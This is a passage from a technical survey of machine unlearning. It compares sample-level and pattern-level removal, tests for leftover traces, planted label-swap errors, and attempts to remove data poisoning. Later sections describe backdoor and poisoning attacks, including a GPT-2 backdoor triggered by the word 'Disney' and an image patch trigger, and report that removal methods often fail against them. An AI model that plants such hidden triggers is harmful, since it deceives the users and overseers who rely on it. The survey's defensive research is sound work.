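Let D be the training set, A the training procedure and S the forget set, and let S_full be all the training samples that carry the pattern, found or not. An unlearning method U takes the trained network A(D), the forget set and the training data, and produces a new network. The two aims are:

sample-level removal: U(A(D), S, D) ≈ A(D∖S)

pattern-level removal: U(A(D), S, D) ≈ A(D∖S_full)

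The method receives the same things in both cases. For pattern-level removal, it has to generalise from the forget set to the rest of S_full, much as a model generalises from its training samples to new inputs. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a forget set containing only part of S_full doesn't determine what the pattern is. If the engineer's 100 photographs all show cats, the pattern could be "marked cats are trucks" or "marked animals are trucks", and someone has to decide which to remove.

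The sign ≈ stands for a comparison of probabilities, because retraining and unlearning both give a slightly different network each time. The established definition, which borrows from differential privacy, has two tolerances, ε and δ. For every set R of possible networks, it requires

P[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · P[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ,

and the same with the two probabilities swapped. In plain words, take any property that a finished network might have. Retraining produces a network with that property with some probability, and the unlearning method must do so with nearly the same probability. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, if half of all retrained networks call a certain photograph a truck, then between about 45% and 55% of the unlearned networks must do so too.

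This defines sample-level removal. Triantafillou and colleagues only sketch a definition of pattern-level removal. They replace S with S_full in the reference network but do not specify how to measure closeness.

The definition does not require the unlearned network to get the forget samples wrong. If they are 100 ordinary photographs of trucks, a network retrained without them will still recognise them, and so should the unlearned one. The effect of sample-level removal on a network depends on the forget set's self-influence, or memorisation, and its cross-influence on other samples.

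| Self-influence | Cross-influence | Effect of sample-level removal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The network doesn't change | 100 ordinary trucks |
| High | Low | The forget samples lose their labels, and other predictions stay the same | The lone cat labelled "truck" |
| High | High | Predictions on other inputs change too | All 500 marked images |

These are the influences of the forget set as a whole. Averaging its members' scores would wrongly put the 500 marked images in the top row.

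The two aims differ most clearly for a network trained with differential privacy. Its guarantee has the same form as the definition above, so the network already meets that definition for the deletion of any single sample and needs no change. Removing a pattern would still require a large change if the network had learned it from many samples together. The guarantee for deleting samples weakens as the forget set grows. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.1 for one sample, but for 50 samples the factor is e^(50ε), or about 148.

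The two aims coincide when the forget set contains every training sample that carries the pattern, because S and S_full are then the same. Triantafillou and colleagues mention one other case, in which removing the forget set destroys the pattern in the remaining data, and they say it will not happen in practice. That claim may be too strong. If the engineer had found 497 of the 500 marked images, the network might learn very little from the last three, and the two reference networks would behave almost alike.

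They also answer two objections. The first is that researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues reply that nobody has said whether these names describe a method's input or its output. In both cases the input is a set of samples, and the output can range from no change to the loss of a whole concept. Naming the reference network removes the ambiguity.

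The other objection is that no general distinction is needed if each paper states its own problem clearly. But a shared vocabulary would help researchers compare results and choose suitable tests. This is mostly an argument from convenience, though the confusion is real. For example, some methods stop a language model from producing a given text but leave it able to paraphrase the contents, and whether that counts as a failure depends on what the method was meant to do.

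Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of pattern-level removal applies only when a pattern has a set of source samples that could in principle be left out of training. A general capability, such as detecting edges in images, may come from many different samples, with no natural subset of the data corresponding to it. For such capabilities, the reference network A(D∖S_full) has no clear meaning.

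### Which aim fits which occasion

A person who asks a company to delete their data is asking for sample-level removal, which should leave the company with the network it would have had without that data. Someone correcting a bias or a poisoning attack needs pattern-level removal, because the harm lies in how the network treats new inputs and they can rarely be certain they have found every bad sample. A copyright claim can require sample-level removal of a particular text or pattern-level removal of an artist's style.

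Training data can imply personal information as well as state it. Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, summarise a meeting between researchers and data protection regulators. The researchers distinguished observable information, which appears in the training data, from latent information, which follows from combining several pieces of it. If one text states that Lucy will be at John's house on Saturday and another that John's house is in Washington, the data contain the latent information that Lucy will be in Washington. Retraining can leave out only texts that someone has identified, and it gives no guarantee about what a model can infer from the rest. Similarly, a model trained entirely on images free of copyright may still be able to depict a copyrighted character.

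The researchers agreed that developers did not yet routinely retrain models or change their parameters to meet such requests. Most relied on filters that block unwanted outputs. A filter does not change the network, so it achieves neither kind of removal, though it may be enough when only the outputs matter.

Regulators have sometimes avoided the technical problem by ordering a company to destroy the whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised a settlement with Everalbum, the developer of a photo app. According to the complaint, the app switched on face recognition automatically for most users, and the company kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, although it had promised to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those people's photographs and videos, and the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' uploads.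 The law firm Mintz (2024) notes that the order covered any model developed "in whole or in part" from the data and gave the company ninety days to comply. The FTC had first used this remedy in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica.

Another law firm, Locke Lord (2024), reports that by 2023 the FTC had also imposed similar terms on Kurbo, Ring and Edmodo. Other enforcers in the United States and abroad adopted the idea and, according to the legal paper *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, extended it beyond cases of unlawfully collected data.

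The FTC may now be moving away from data-deletion remedies. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador as saying in March 2026 that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", although he added that all options remained available. A settlement with the dating site OkCupid on the same day required no deletion. Clarifai, which had received OkCupid's photographs in 2014 and which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, nevertheless deleted about three million of them and the face-recognition models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

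Destroying a model removes every effect of its training data, so nobody has to choose between the two aims or test the result. The company faces that choice again when it trains a replacement on the data it may keep. The replacement is the reference network for sample-level removal, and it will have learned any pattern that the remaining data teach.

### What the usual tests detect

Membership inference, the attack that Carlini and colleagues used to measure exposure, is a test for memorisation. If the attack can still identify the forget samples better than it could in a retrained network, the unlearned network has kept something specific to them. But the attack can easily miss a pattern. In the engineer's case, it might not detect the 100 removed photographs even though the network still classifies marked animals as trucks. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest also running the attack on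 samples that carry the pattern but lie outside the forget set. If it can identify those samples as training data, they are still influencing the network.

If the aim of unlearning is to match retraining, an attack score can be too low. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) reports CIFAR-10 experiments in which the attack score was 81.1% for the original network and 26.3% for one retrained without the class to be forgotten. Two unlearning methods brought the score below 5%, which would itself distinguish the unlearned networks from a retrained one.

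Weight distance measures how far the network's parameters are from those of a retrained network. A large distance is weak evidence that the forget set still has an influence, because two retrainings from different random starts can also end up far apart. Goel and colleagues point out that a network with random parameters contains nothing from the forget set, yet it is far from any trained network. The distances also can't be compared between architectures, or between networks trained with different amounts of weight decay.

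Output similarity has the same weakness. The tester compares the class probabilities of the unlearned and retrained networks, or which classes they confuse with each other, on a chosen set of inputs. This can reveal a surviving pattern only if the set includes inputs from the affected domain, which is all inputs, seen or unseen, on which the pattern changes the network's predictions.

The most direct test of pattern-level removal is to count the network's mistakes on unseen, correctly labelled inputs from the affected domain. Goel and colleagues count only the mistakes that the pattern would produce. A tester who counted every mistake could confuse a damaged network with one that had kept the pattern. For example, a network guessing at random among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time but makes any particular mistake only 10% of the time. The tester has to know what the pattern is, which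 is why Goel and colleagues plant an error of their own (the next section describes how).

Time to relearn is the number of epochs of further training needed to bring a network's loss on the forget set below a chosen threshold. A network that relearns much faster than a retrained one has probably kept some information about that set. Goel and colleagues class this as a test of memorisation only, and they warn that the result depends on the threshold and the learning rate. It can still reveal differences that accuracy misses. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) tested NegGrad+, a method that raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Across three accuracy measures and a membership inference attack, the unlearned network differed from a retrained one by only 2.7 points on average. However, it relearned the forget set in one epoch, whereas the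 retrained network needed about 17.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal representations while the network stays fixed. It can detect information that the network's outputs don't show. It can also detect information that a competent network would have without ever seeing the forget set, so the probe's accuracy means little without the same measurement on a network retrained without that set.

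### Close in weights, far apart in behaviour

Goel and colleagues prove that two networks can be nearly identical in weights and test error and still differ completely in other respects. Theorem 1 in their paper involves the test error R, the adversarial error R_adv (the share of inputs that the network gets wrong when someone may make a small deliberate change to each) and the unfairness Γ (the difference in accuracy between groups). There is a distribution of data for which, however small one makes β and α, two networks with parameters W₁ and W₂ satisfy all of the following:

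‖W₁ − W₂‖ ≤ β

R(W₁) ≤ R(W₂) + α

R_adv(W₁) ≥ R_adv(W₂) + 1 − 2α

Γ(W₁) = Γ(W₂) − 1.

With α = 0.01, the adversarial errors differ by at least 98 percentage points. The last line means that one network is equally accurate for both groups, while the other is always right about one group and always wrong about the other.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. For 99% of inputs, x₁ is +1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". For the other 1%, the minority group, those signs are reversed. In both groups, x₂ is +0.01 for "yes" and −0.01 for "no".

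A network with weights (0, 0.001) relies entirely on x₂. It is always right, but shifting x₂ by 0.02 reverses every answer. A network with weights (0.001, 0) relies entirely on x₁. Small shifts don't change its answers, but it is wrong about the whole minority group. Their test errors are 0% and 1%, and their weights are only 0.0014 apart. Shrinking both sets of weights brings them closer without changing any answers.

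The theorem concerns linear networks, which have no non-linear step between their layers, and it proves that such pairs exist, not that unlearning methods produce them. In the invented example, dividing the distance by the size of the weights would expose the difference. The theorem still shows that a network with the right weights and the right test error has not necessarily lost the effects of the forget set, which may remain in properties that nobody measured. Goel and colleagues conclude that a tester should either measure properties such as robustness and fairness directly or choose a forget set whose effect is known in advance.

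### Traces behind clean outputs

Several studies from 2026 looked inside networks whose outputs suggested successful removal. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed whole classes from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, then froze each network and trained a new last layer on the full training data, including the removed classes. The table gives the new layer's accuracy, in per cent, on unseen images of the removed classes. Random-label trains the network further on the forget set with random labels. SCRUB pushes the network's answers away from the original network's on the forget set and keeps them close to the original's elsewhere.

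| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-10, 3 classes | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 66.1 |
| Retrained | 77.4 | 67.3 | 85.2 | 60.9 | 30.4 |
| Random-label | 92.5 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 57.8 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 78.2 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 56.9 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 73.9 | 67.2 | 62.3 | 54.7 |

The networks produced by the three unlearning methods got at most 5.5% of these images right with their own last layers. Gao and colleagues found that the methods had mostly disconnected the last layer from representations that were still there. Images of a removed class still formed a cluster, but the last layer's weights for that class no longer pointed towards it. Changing only the last layer worked about as well as changing the whole network. On CIFAR-10, Random-label gave 0% accuracy on the removed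 class either way, and its accuracy on the other classes was 93.4% when it changed only the last layer and 92.9% when it changed the whole network.

The other rows should be compared with the row for retrained networks. Those networks never saw the removed classes, yet a new last layer could recognise up to 85% of images from those classes, because features learned from other classes are also useful for new ones. Only accuracy above that of a retrained network suggests that something survived removal. For one CIFAR-10 class, Random-label exceeds retraining by 15 points, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ fall below it. For one CIFAR-100 class, all three fall below it. When Gao and colleagues removed several classes at once, all three methods exceeded retraining, by between 1 and 27 points.

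They also propose their own method, which often pushes the probe's accuracy well below the retrained network's, and they count this as an improvement. If the aim is to match retraining, a score that is too low is also a deviation.

A single retrained network is an unreliable reference, so Yong and colleagues retrained ten networks on CIFAR-10 without one class. They compared representations using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. On images of the removed class, pairs of retrained networks scored between about 0.78 and 0.84, and a further retrained network, held out as a check, scored 0.80. Seven unlearning methods scored between 0.02 and 0.63. Six of the methods fell outside the range of normal retraining on all six measures of this kind, and the seventh did so on four. The check network did not fall clearly outside the range on any measure, though one result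 was inconclusive.

A network can differ from a retrained one without remembering the removed class. The method that scored 0.02 had damaged the network so badly that it classified only 27.6% of the retained images correctly. Yong and colleagues therefore added a relearning test. They trained the networks on five images of the removed class and counted the epochs until accuracy on that class's test images reached 90%.

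Seven of the ten retrained networks reached 90%, taking 44 to 48 epochs. Networks unlearned with the SSD method took 25 to 35, and two of the three unlearned with POUR-D took 15 or 16, while the third never succeeded. Both methods also did better than retraining on the other classes, so their networks had probably kept something useful about the removed one. Networks unlearned with SCRUB took only 4 or 5 epochs, but by then they misclassified every test image from the other classes. Those unlearned with Amnesiac never reached 90%, even though their representations were among the least similar to those of the retrained networks. Similarity scores alone would not have distinguished these cases.

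Hsu and colleagues looked for traces in the immediate surroundings of each forget sample. They altered a forget sample x slightly and at random to get x′, and compared how often the unlearned network m and the retrained network a still gave it the correct label y:

r = P[m(x′) = y] / P[a(x′) = y].

An unlearned network has residual knowledge of a removed sample if it recognises altered copies of that sample more often than a network never trained on the original, which makes the ratio of the two rates greater than 1. In the experiments, half of one class was removed, so a retrained network could still recognise the class from the other half, and on CIFAR-10 it classified 90.5% of the removed samples correctly. With alterations too small to notice, more than 7% of the removed samples showed residual knowledge.

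An ordinary comparison with retraining would have revealed some of these traces, because two methods that trained only on the retain set left accuracy on the forget samples at 100%. A more telling case is a method based on a linear approximation of the network, tested on a reduced CIFAR-10 with five classes. It came within about 1.3 points of retraining on forget-set error and 0.6 points on test accuracy, but its ratio stayed above 1.

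Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement on altered inputs is unavoidable even for methods that satisfy the (ε, δ) definition. The result is limited because it assumes that the two networks already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs, and the probability it guarantees is at most 2δ/(1 − e^−ε), or about 0.003% when ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

Language models can keep traces of memorised text after they stop reciting it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes to distinguish texts that a model had memorised, such as the opening of a software licence, from paraphrases that it had not. They tested each probe on a text left out of its training, so that it could not succeed just by recognising particular words. They then subtracted the accuracy of probes that distinguished one set of unmemorised paraphrases from another. The remaining advantage was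 between 0.19 and 0.35 in three models. Part of this advantage did not come from memorisation, since a model with random parameters showed an advantage of 0.19, compared with 0.32 for its trained counterpart.

On Pythia-70M, a small language model, four unlearning methods left the probe's accuracy between 0.857 and 0.929, compared with 0.929 before. This is limited evidence, because on a closely related measure a probe with shuffled labels reaches 0.929 about one time in twenty. A controlled experiment by Rupa and Andy gives better evidence. They trained a small model that had memorised planted sentences to imitate one that had never seen them. The chance that it would recall a sentence fell to 0.00003, but the probe still scored 0.922, compared with at most 0.661 on the model it imitated.

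After one erasure method, the probe misclassified every left-out text, giving an accuracy of 0%. An auditor could mistake this for complete erasure, even though reversing the probe's answers gives 100%. It is safer to report the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, and to compare it with the same measure calculated on shuffled labels.

### Surviving patterns or surviving memories

The traces in these experiments differ in kind. Gao and colleagues and Yong and colleagues both removed entire classes, so the forget set contained every sample that carried the pattern, and removing the samples and removing the pattern became the same aim. They also measured recovery on images that the networks had never seen. Any recovery beyond that of a retrained network therefore reflects something the class's images taught the network jointly, which is closer to a surviving pattern than to a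 stored image. This pattern is dormant because the network's own last layer no longer uses it.

Hsu and colleagues describe their traces as leftover "implicit generalization" around the forget samples. This generalisation extends only to barely altered copies of a single image, much as a memorised photograph influences its near-duplicates, so it is probably better seen as memorisation with a slightly wider reach. Rupa and Andy's probe detects whether a model has memorised a text, but doesn't measure how the model treats new ones. It may not even detect the information that the model uses to recite. When Rupa and Andy erased the probe's direction from one layer of Pythia-70M, the probe's advantage at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model went on reciting the texts almost as before.

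None of the four studies planted a harmful pattern, removed it and then looked for traces of it in representations of unseen inputs. For the yellow square, such a test would have to measure whether the square still moves the representation of an animal towards that of a truck, and whether it does so more than in networks that never trained on marked photographs. Detecting the square with a probe would not show that the harmful pattern remained, because a network that never trained on marked photographs would probably represent a yellow square too.

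## Testing a removal method with a planted error

If the engineer has found all the bad samples in the training data, retraining without them achieves both sample-level and pattern-level removal. It can be hard to tell whether a method that uses less compute has done as well, because nobody knows exactly what the bad samples taught the network. Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by planting their own error, so they know in advance which mistakes to count.

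### The interclass confusion test

The test has five steps. The numbers below are for CIFAR-10, where Goel and colleagues trained on 40,000 images.

1. Choose two classes and take the same number of training samples from each, *n* in all. Goel and colleagues took 2,000 cats and 2,000 dogs, half of the training images in each class.
2. Swap the labels, so that these cats carry the label "dog" and these dogs the label "cat".
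3. Train a network on the whole training set, including the swapped samples.
4. Give the removal method all *n* swapped samples as its forget set.
5. Count how often the resulting network takes one class for the other, both on the swapped samples and on unseen photographs of cats and dogs.

The count in the last step gives the targeted error:

targeted error = (C_AB + C_BA) / (N_A + N_B).

Here C_AB is the number of images of class A that the network assigns to class B, C_BA is the reverse, and N_A and N_B are the total numbers of images in each class. An image's class is its true label. A cat classified as a frog doesn't count as a targeted error. The targeted error measures memorisation on the swapped samples and property generalisation on unseen images.

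The retain set contains no swapped labels, so no network trained on it could have learned the swap, whatever its architecture or training settings. If the network still confuses the swapped classes much more often after removal than a retrained network does, some effect of the forget set must remain.

A removal method also has to teach the network to tell cats from dogs, which it never learned to do. The original network was trained with half of the cat and dog labels swapped, so it can do little better than guess between the two. A network retrained on the correctly labelled half learns the difference, and a method that only erases, without using the retain set, will probably fail to match it.

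### Retraining only the last layers

To see how sensitive the test is, Goel and colleagues produced networks that had kept different amounts of the forget set's influence. They used two simple removal methods, which later studies have used as baselines. EU-k ("exact unlearning" of the last *k* layers) freezes the earlier layers, resets the last *k* to random values and retrains them on the retain set. CF-k ("catastrophic forgetting") also freezes the earlier layers, but it continues training the last *k* from their current values, for half as many epochs. It relies on the fact that networks tend to lose what they no longer train on.

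If *k* covers the whole network, EU-k is the same as retraining. A smaller *k* takes less computation but leaves more of the old network in place, so a good test should give EU-k steadily better scores as *k* grows. The confusion test's scores improved in this way on a 110-layer network, for both memorisation and property generalisation. CF-k removed nearly as much as EU-k in about half the time.

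The test could still detect leftover confusion after EU-k had retrained almost 30% of the layers. But once it had retrained more than about half, Goel and colleagues could not tell whether most of the information had gone or the test had stopped detecting it.

### Reading the two errors together

Memorisation causes only part of the error on the swapped samples. As with the cats labelled "object", another part comes from what the other mislabelled samples taught the network. The error on unseen images includes this second part and the confusion that any network would show, but no memorisation. Since the swapped and unseen images come from the same two classes, subtracting the unseen error from the swapped error gives a rough estimate of memorisation.

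The table applies this to the counts that Goel and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, whose test set has 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs.

| Network | Swapped samples confused, of 4,000 | Unseen images confused, of 2,000 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,016 (75.4%) | 927 (46.4%) | 29 |
| Last 10 layers fine-tuned (CF-10) | 1,226 (30.7%) | 335 (16.8%) | 14 |
| Last 50 layers fine-tuned (CF-50) | 569 (14.2%) | 229 (11.5%) | 3 |
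| Retrained | 390 (9.8%) | 184 (9.2%) | 1 |

The retrained network was trained without any swapped labels, but it still confuses about 9% of unseen cats and dogs. A removal method that worked perfectly would therefore also leave about 9%, and any confusion above that comes from the pattern. The original network's error on the swapped samples is 66 points above the retrained network's. About 37 of those points come from the pattern and only about 29 from memorisation, so attributing the whole excess to memorisation would be wrong for more than half of it.

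Fine-tuning ten layers removed about four fifths of the pattern but only about half of the memorisation. The same method was much less effective on CIFAR-100, where Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of 200 maple trees and 200 oaks. After fine-tuning, the network confused 325 of the 400 swapped samples, down from 395, and 57 of the 200 unseen images, down from 70. After retraining, it confused 31 of the unseen images.

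One of the two errors can also occur without the other. With small numbers of swaps, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) found no significant effect on unseen images of the two classes, although the networks kept misclassifying the swapped training samples after removal. To measure the pattern, a tester has to plant enough errors to create one. Removal is also harder when the two classes are similar, such as cats and dogs, than when they are dissimilar, such as frogs and horses.

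### Why deleting clean data is a weak test

Researchers more often test removal methods by deleting clean data, and many delete random samples, which leaves little change for a tester to detect. In *MUBox*, a comparison of 23 removal methods, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) deleted 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images and retrained. The new network still classified 90.1% of the deleted images correctly, and its test accuracy was 92.93%, compared with 93.24% before. The remaining images had taught it nearly everything that the deleted ones could. Goel and colleagues had to delete about half of the training data before the error on unseen images clearly distinguished thorough removal from partial removal.

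Removal methods are also hard to test on clean data, because a network gets worse both when it forgets good samples and when the method damages it. Forgetting samples with a planted error should make the network better.

The other common test is to delete a whole class. Most of the methods that Li and colleagues tried did well on it, and they warn that the literature's focus on this test may hide failures in harder cases. The following figures from Goel and colleagues, who used five CIFAR-10 classes and a 20-layer network, suggest why the test is easy. Targeted error is the percentage of the deleted class's images that the network still assigns to that class.

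| Network | Deleted training images (memorisation) | Unseen images (property generalisation) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| Last layer retrained | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| Last 10 layers retrained | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Fully retrained | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In this table, retraining one layer appears to remove most of the memorisation, and retraining ten appears to remove nearly all of it. On the full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, retraining only the last of 110 layers matched full retraining on every measure of memorisation. But when Goel and colleagues applied the same method to the swapped cats and dogs, most of the information about the forget set remained.

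The likely reason is the disconnected last layer that Gao and colleagues later described. If the retain set has no images of a class, a new last layer never learns to predict that class, whatever the earlier layers have kept. In the confusion test, the network must still predict both labels, so the new last layer has to separate cats from dogs using representations that the swapped labels helped to shape, and its answers still show the old confusion.

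Class deletion can also make a removal method look successful when it has ruined the network. Two published methods, Amnesiac and L-CODEC, reduced the targeted error to between 20% and 22%. Random guessing among five classes would give about the same result, and these networks were close to guessing, with test errors of 74.3% and 80.3%.

### Random errors and repeated errors

Swapping cat and dog labels makes them wrong in a consistent way. To separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of consistency, Goel and colleagues gave each of 4,000 randomly chosen training images a random wrong label and used those images as the forget set. The networks memorised the labels, and the error on these images revealed incomplete removal as effectively as it did in the confusion test. However, the random errors produced no generalised property that could be detected on unseen images.

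The random errors also reduced accuracy on unseen images. The appendix to the same paper gives a test error of 14.3% for the network trained on them and 8.8% for the retrained one, a difference of about 550 mistakes on 10,000 test images. The swap did a similar amount of damage, adding 743 confusions between cats and dogs. But with ten classes, there are 90 ways to mistake one class for another. If spread evenly, the extra mistakes from the random errors would come to about six of each kind, whereas the swap added several hundred of each of two kinds. Random errors therefore leave a general loss of accuracy to repair, without a particular kind of mistake that a tester can count.

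Early stopping and CutMix, two standard techniques against overfitting, sharply reduced the original network's memorisation of the swapped samples before any removal, but made little difference to its confusion on unseen images. Early stopping ends training sooner (here after half the epochs), and CutMix pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. A tester who measured only memorisation would have greatly underestimated the planted error's effect on these networks.

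The share of wrong labels may explain why this seems to conflict with Nakkiran and Bansal's result that a network stopped early does not reproduce the labelling errors in its training data. When 30% of the cats are mislabelled, a network that doesn't memorise the exceptions can still learn the correct majority label. Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on half of each class, so neither label had a majority. Early stopping may protect better against a smaller swap.

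The two techniques did make later removal easier. When Goel and colleagues used both in the original training, a method that changed only the last ten layers removed almost as much as one that changed 50 layers of an ordinary network.

### Passing with swapped labels

*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), which introduced the SCRUB method, includes an independent, much smaller run of the confusion test. The training data had five classes with 100 images each, and the experimenters swapped the labels of 50 images in each of two classes. The original network confused 92 of the 200 test images from those classes, or 46%, almost the same share as in the experiment on cats and dogs. It still confused 79 after fine-tuning on the retain set, 85 after CF-k and 63 after EU-k. SCRUB reduced the number to 19.7 on average, close to the 18.3 of a retrained network.

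Fine-tuning did far worse here than CF-50 did on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that the original network already classified every retained image of the two classes correctly, so further training on those images changed it little. The retain set was also tiny.

A low targeted error can hide other mistakes, as happened with another method, Bad-T, which trains the network to imitate a deliberately poor one on the forget set. Bad-T left only 27 confusions between the two classes, but it had mostly replaced that kind of mistake with others. The network misclassified 47.3% of the images from those classes, compared with 24.0% for the retrained network and 19.0% for SCRUB.

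*Forget or Fine-tune?* (Santana and Cordeiro, 2026), a larger and more recent comparison, gave five methods the full list of wrong labels and varied the type of error. When 40% of labels had moved between similar classes, every method except NegGrad, which only raises the loss on the forget set, came very close to the test accuracy of retraining. Plain fine-tuning had more trouble with errors that depended on the content of the image, and methods that trained the network on new random labels for the forget set did better on them. With half of the CIFAR-100 labels affected, one such method came within about three points of retraining and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.10. These comparisons use test accuracy alone, so they don't show whether the networks still remembered the wrong labels.

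One of their experiments suggests that retraining may be the wrong target for a removal method, because it removes all the influence of bad samples and some of that influence may be worth keeping. They replaced 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images with CIFAR-100 images that belonged to none of the ten classes, and gave each an arbitrary label. The network trained on this mixture reached 95.11% test accuracy, and retraining without the CIFAR-100 images lowered it to 90.98%. Those images had probably helped the network learn useful features despite their labels, much as Anagnostidis and colleagues observed with random labels and augmentation.

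### Poisoned samples

An attacker chooses bad samples for the damage they do, which should make them harder to remove than an annotator's mistakes. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested eight removal methods on such samples and gave each method the complete list of them. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, to judge whether IMDb film reviews were positive or negative. Each method could use up to a tenth of the original training computation. In most experiments, the poisoned samples made up 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data.

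They used four kinds of poison:

- Targeted poisons are slightly altered training images that make the network misclassify one chosen test image.
- The backdoor works on GPT-2. The attacker changes the training answers for reviews that contain the word "Disney", and success means that the model gives the attacker's answer for unseen reviews with that word.
- Indiscriminate poisons lower accuracy on all test images.
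- Gaussian poisons are ordinary training samples with random noise added. They have hardly any effect on the network's answers, but the tester keeps a record of the noise and can look for traces of it later.

The first three change predictions on unseen inputs, so they test for property generalisation (even if, with a targeted poison, the affected domain is a single image). The Gaussian poisons test for memorisation. To look for a noise vector ξ, the tester takes the clean version of the image and computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels. The score is

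I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖),

where ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the network never trained on ξ, the score follows a standard normal distribution with mean zero. Training on ξ shifts the mean. The tester sets a threshold that only 1% of fresh noise vectors would exceed, and counts how many of the recorded ones exceed it. After perfect removal this detection rate should also be 1%.

The table gives results for ResNet-18, with 1,250 indiscriminate poisons in one experiment and 750 Gaussian poisons in the other.

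| Method | Test accuracy, indiscriminate poisons | Detection rate, Gaussian poisons |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 69.6% | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 86.7% | 2.8% |
| CF-k | 63.8% | 2.7% |
| EU-k | 43.3% | 2.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Retraining | 89.2% | 1.0% (expected) |

Fine-tuning recovered most of the accuracy that the indiscriminate poisons had cost, but it did not reduce the Gaussian signal. CF-k and EU-k, which had done well on Goel and colleagues' swapped labels, made the indiscriminate attack worse. Gradient ascent removed about half of the Gaussian signal, but accuracy fell to 62.1%. The best compromise on the Gaussian poisons was fine-tuning with random noise added to each update, which reduced the detection rate to 1.5% and kept accuracy at 87.3%. More training steps improved this method but not EU-k.

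Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely failed against indiscriminate poisons, but in their own figures it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 84.2%, closing about three quarters of the gap to retraining. Against targeted poisons, they found that no method matched retraining in both removing the attack and keeping accuracy. The attack had failed on 71.2% of the chosen images, leaving nothing to remove, so this evidence covers only the remaining images.

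None of the methods removed the backdoor from GPT-2. Success on one task also did not carry over to another. EU-k reduced the traces of Gaussian noise when GPT-2 had a classification layer, but when the same model wrote its answers as text, EU-k failed against the backdoor and the model's accuracy fell to zero. *Position* (2026), a paper on the use of "unlearning" for language models, argues that such tests are especially informative because they check whether an induced behaviour has gone. Checking only that a model no longer repeats certain outputs would miss a behaviour that remained.

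Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. The first is that poisons move the parameters much further than the same number of clean samples do, so a method with a small compute budget may not be able to move them all the way back. They checked this by training a simple classifier on ResNet-18's features, with 384 poisons in one case and 384 random clean samples in the other.

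The other explanation is that training on clean samples hardly moves the parameters in the direction needed to undo the poisons. In a linear regression on artificial data, the change needed was almost at right angles to the steps that training on clean samples would take. Further training on the retain set then does little to undo the poisons, however long it continues. If this is right, a removal method has to use the poisoned samples themselves. It can't be the whole explanation for deep networks, though, since fine-tuning on clean data repaired most of the damage from indiscriminate poisons in ResNet-18.

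### Cruder attacks

Li and colleagues report better results with simpler attacks. They too gave every method the complete list of poisoned samples. In one attack, they swapped the labels of a total of 2,500 or 5,000 images between five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and frogs. In the other, they put a 4×4-pixel patch in the corner of 5,000 images and labelled them all class 0.

With 2,500 flipped labels, seven methods restored accuracy on unseen images of the affected classes, but after four of them the network still gave most of the forget samples their flipped labels. Li and colleagues count these four as failures to unlearn. It would be more exact to say that they removed the pattern but not the memorisation, which might be acceptable to someone who only cares about new inputs. The ranking of the methods also depended on the number of flipped labels. ℓ₁-sparsity, which pushes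 many parameters to zero, was one of the four, but with 5,000 flipped labels it gave the best balance of any method.

Most methods removed the patch backdoor and kept accuracy high. Retraining left an attack success rate of about 10%, which is the right level because a tenth of the test images belong to class 0. The exceptions included FCS and NIU, two entries from a 2023 unlearning competition that had been among the most effective methods on 2,500 flipped labels. The backdoor still worked 35% of the time after FCS, and its success rate also remained high after NIU. L-CODEC produced a network that assigned nearly every image to class 0.

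These attacks were probably easier to undo than those of Pawelczyk and colleagues. Even with 5,000 flipped labels, nine tenths of each class kept its correct label, and most of the pairs were not very similar. The patch was the same on every image, and the forget set made up a tenth of the training data, so a method had plenty of examples of what it had to remove. Earlier studies had found that SSD, which weakens the parameters most important to the forget set, was at least partly effective against visible triggers, but no setting that Pawelczyk and colleagues tried removed their Gaussian poisons. They give a similar reason for this disagreement.

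### Necessary but not sufficient

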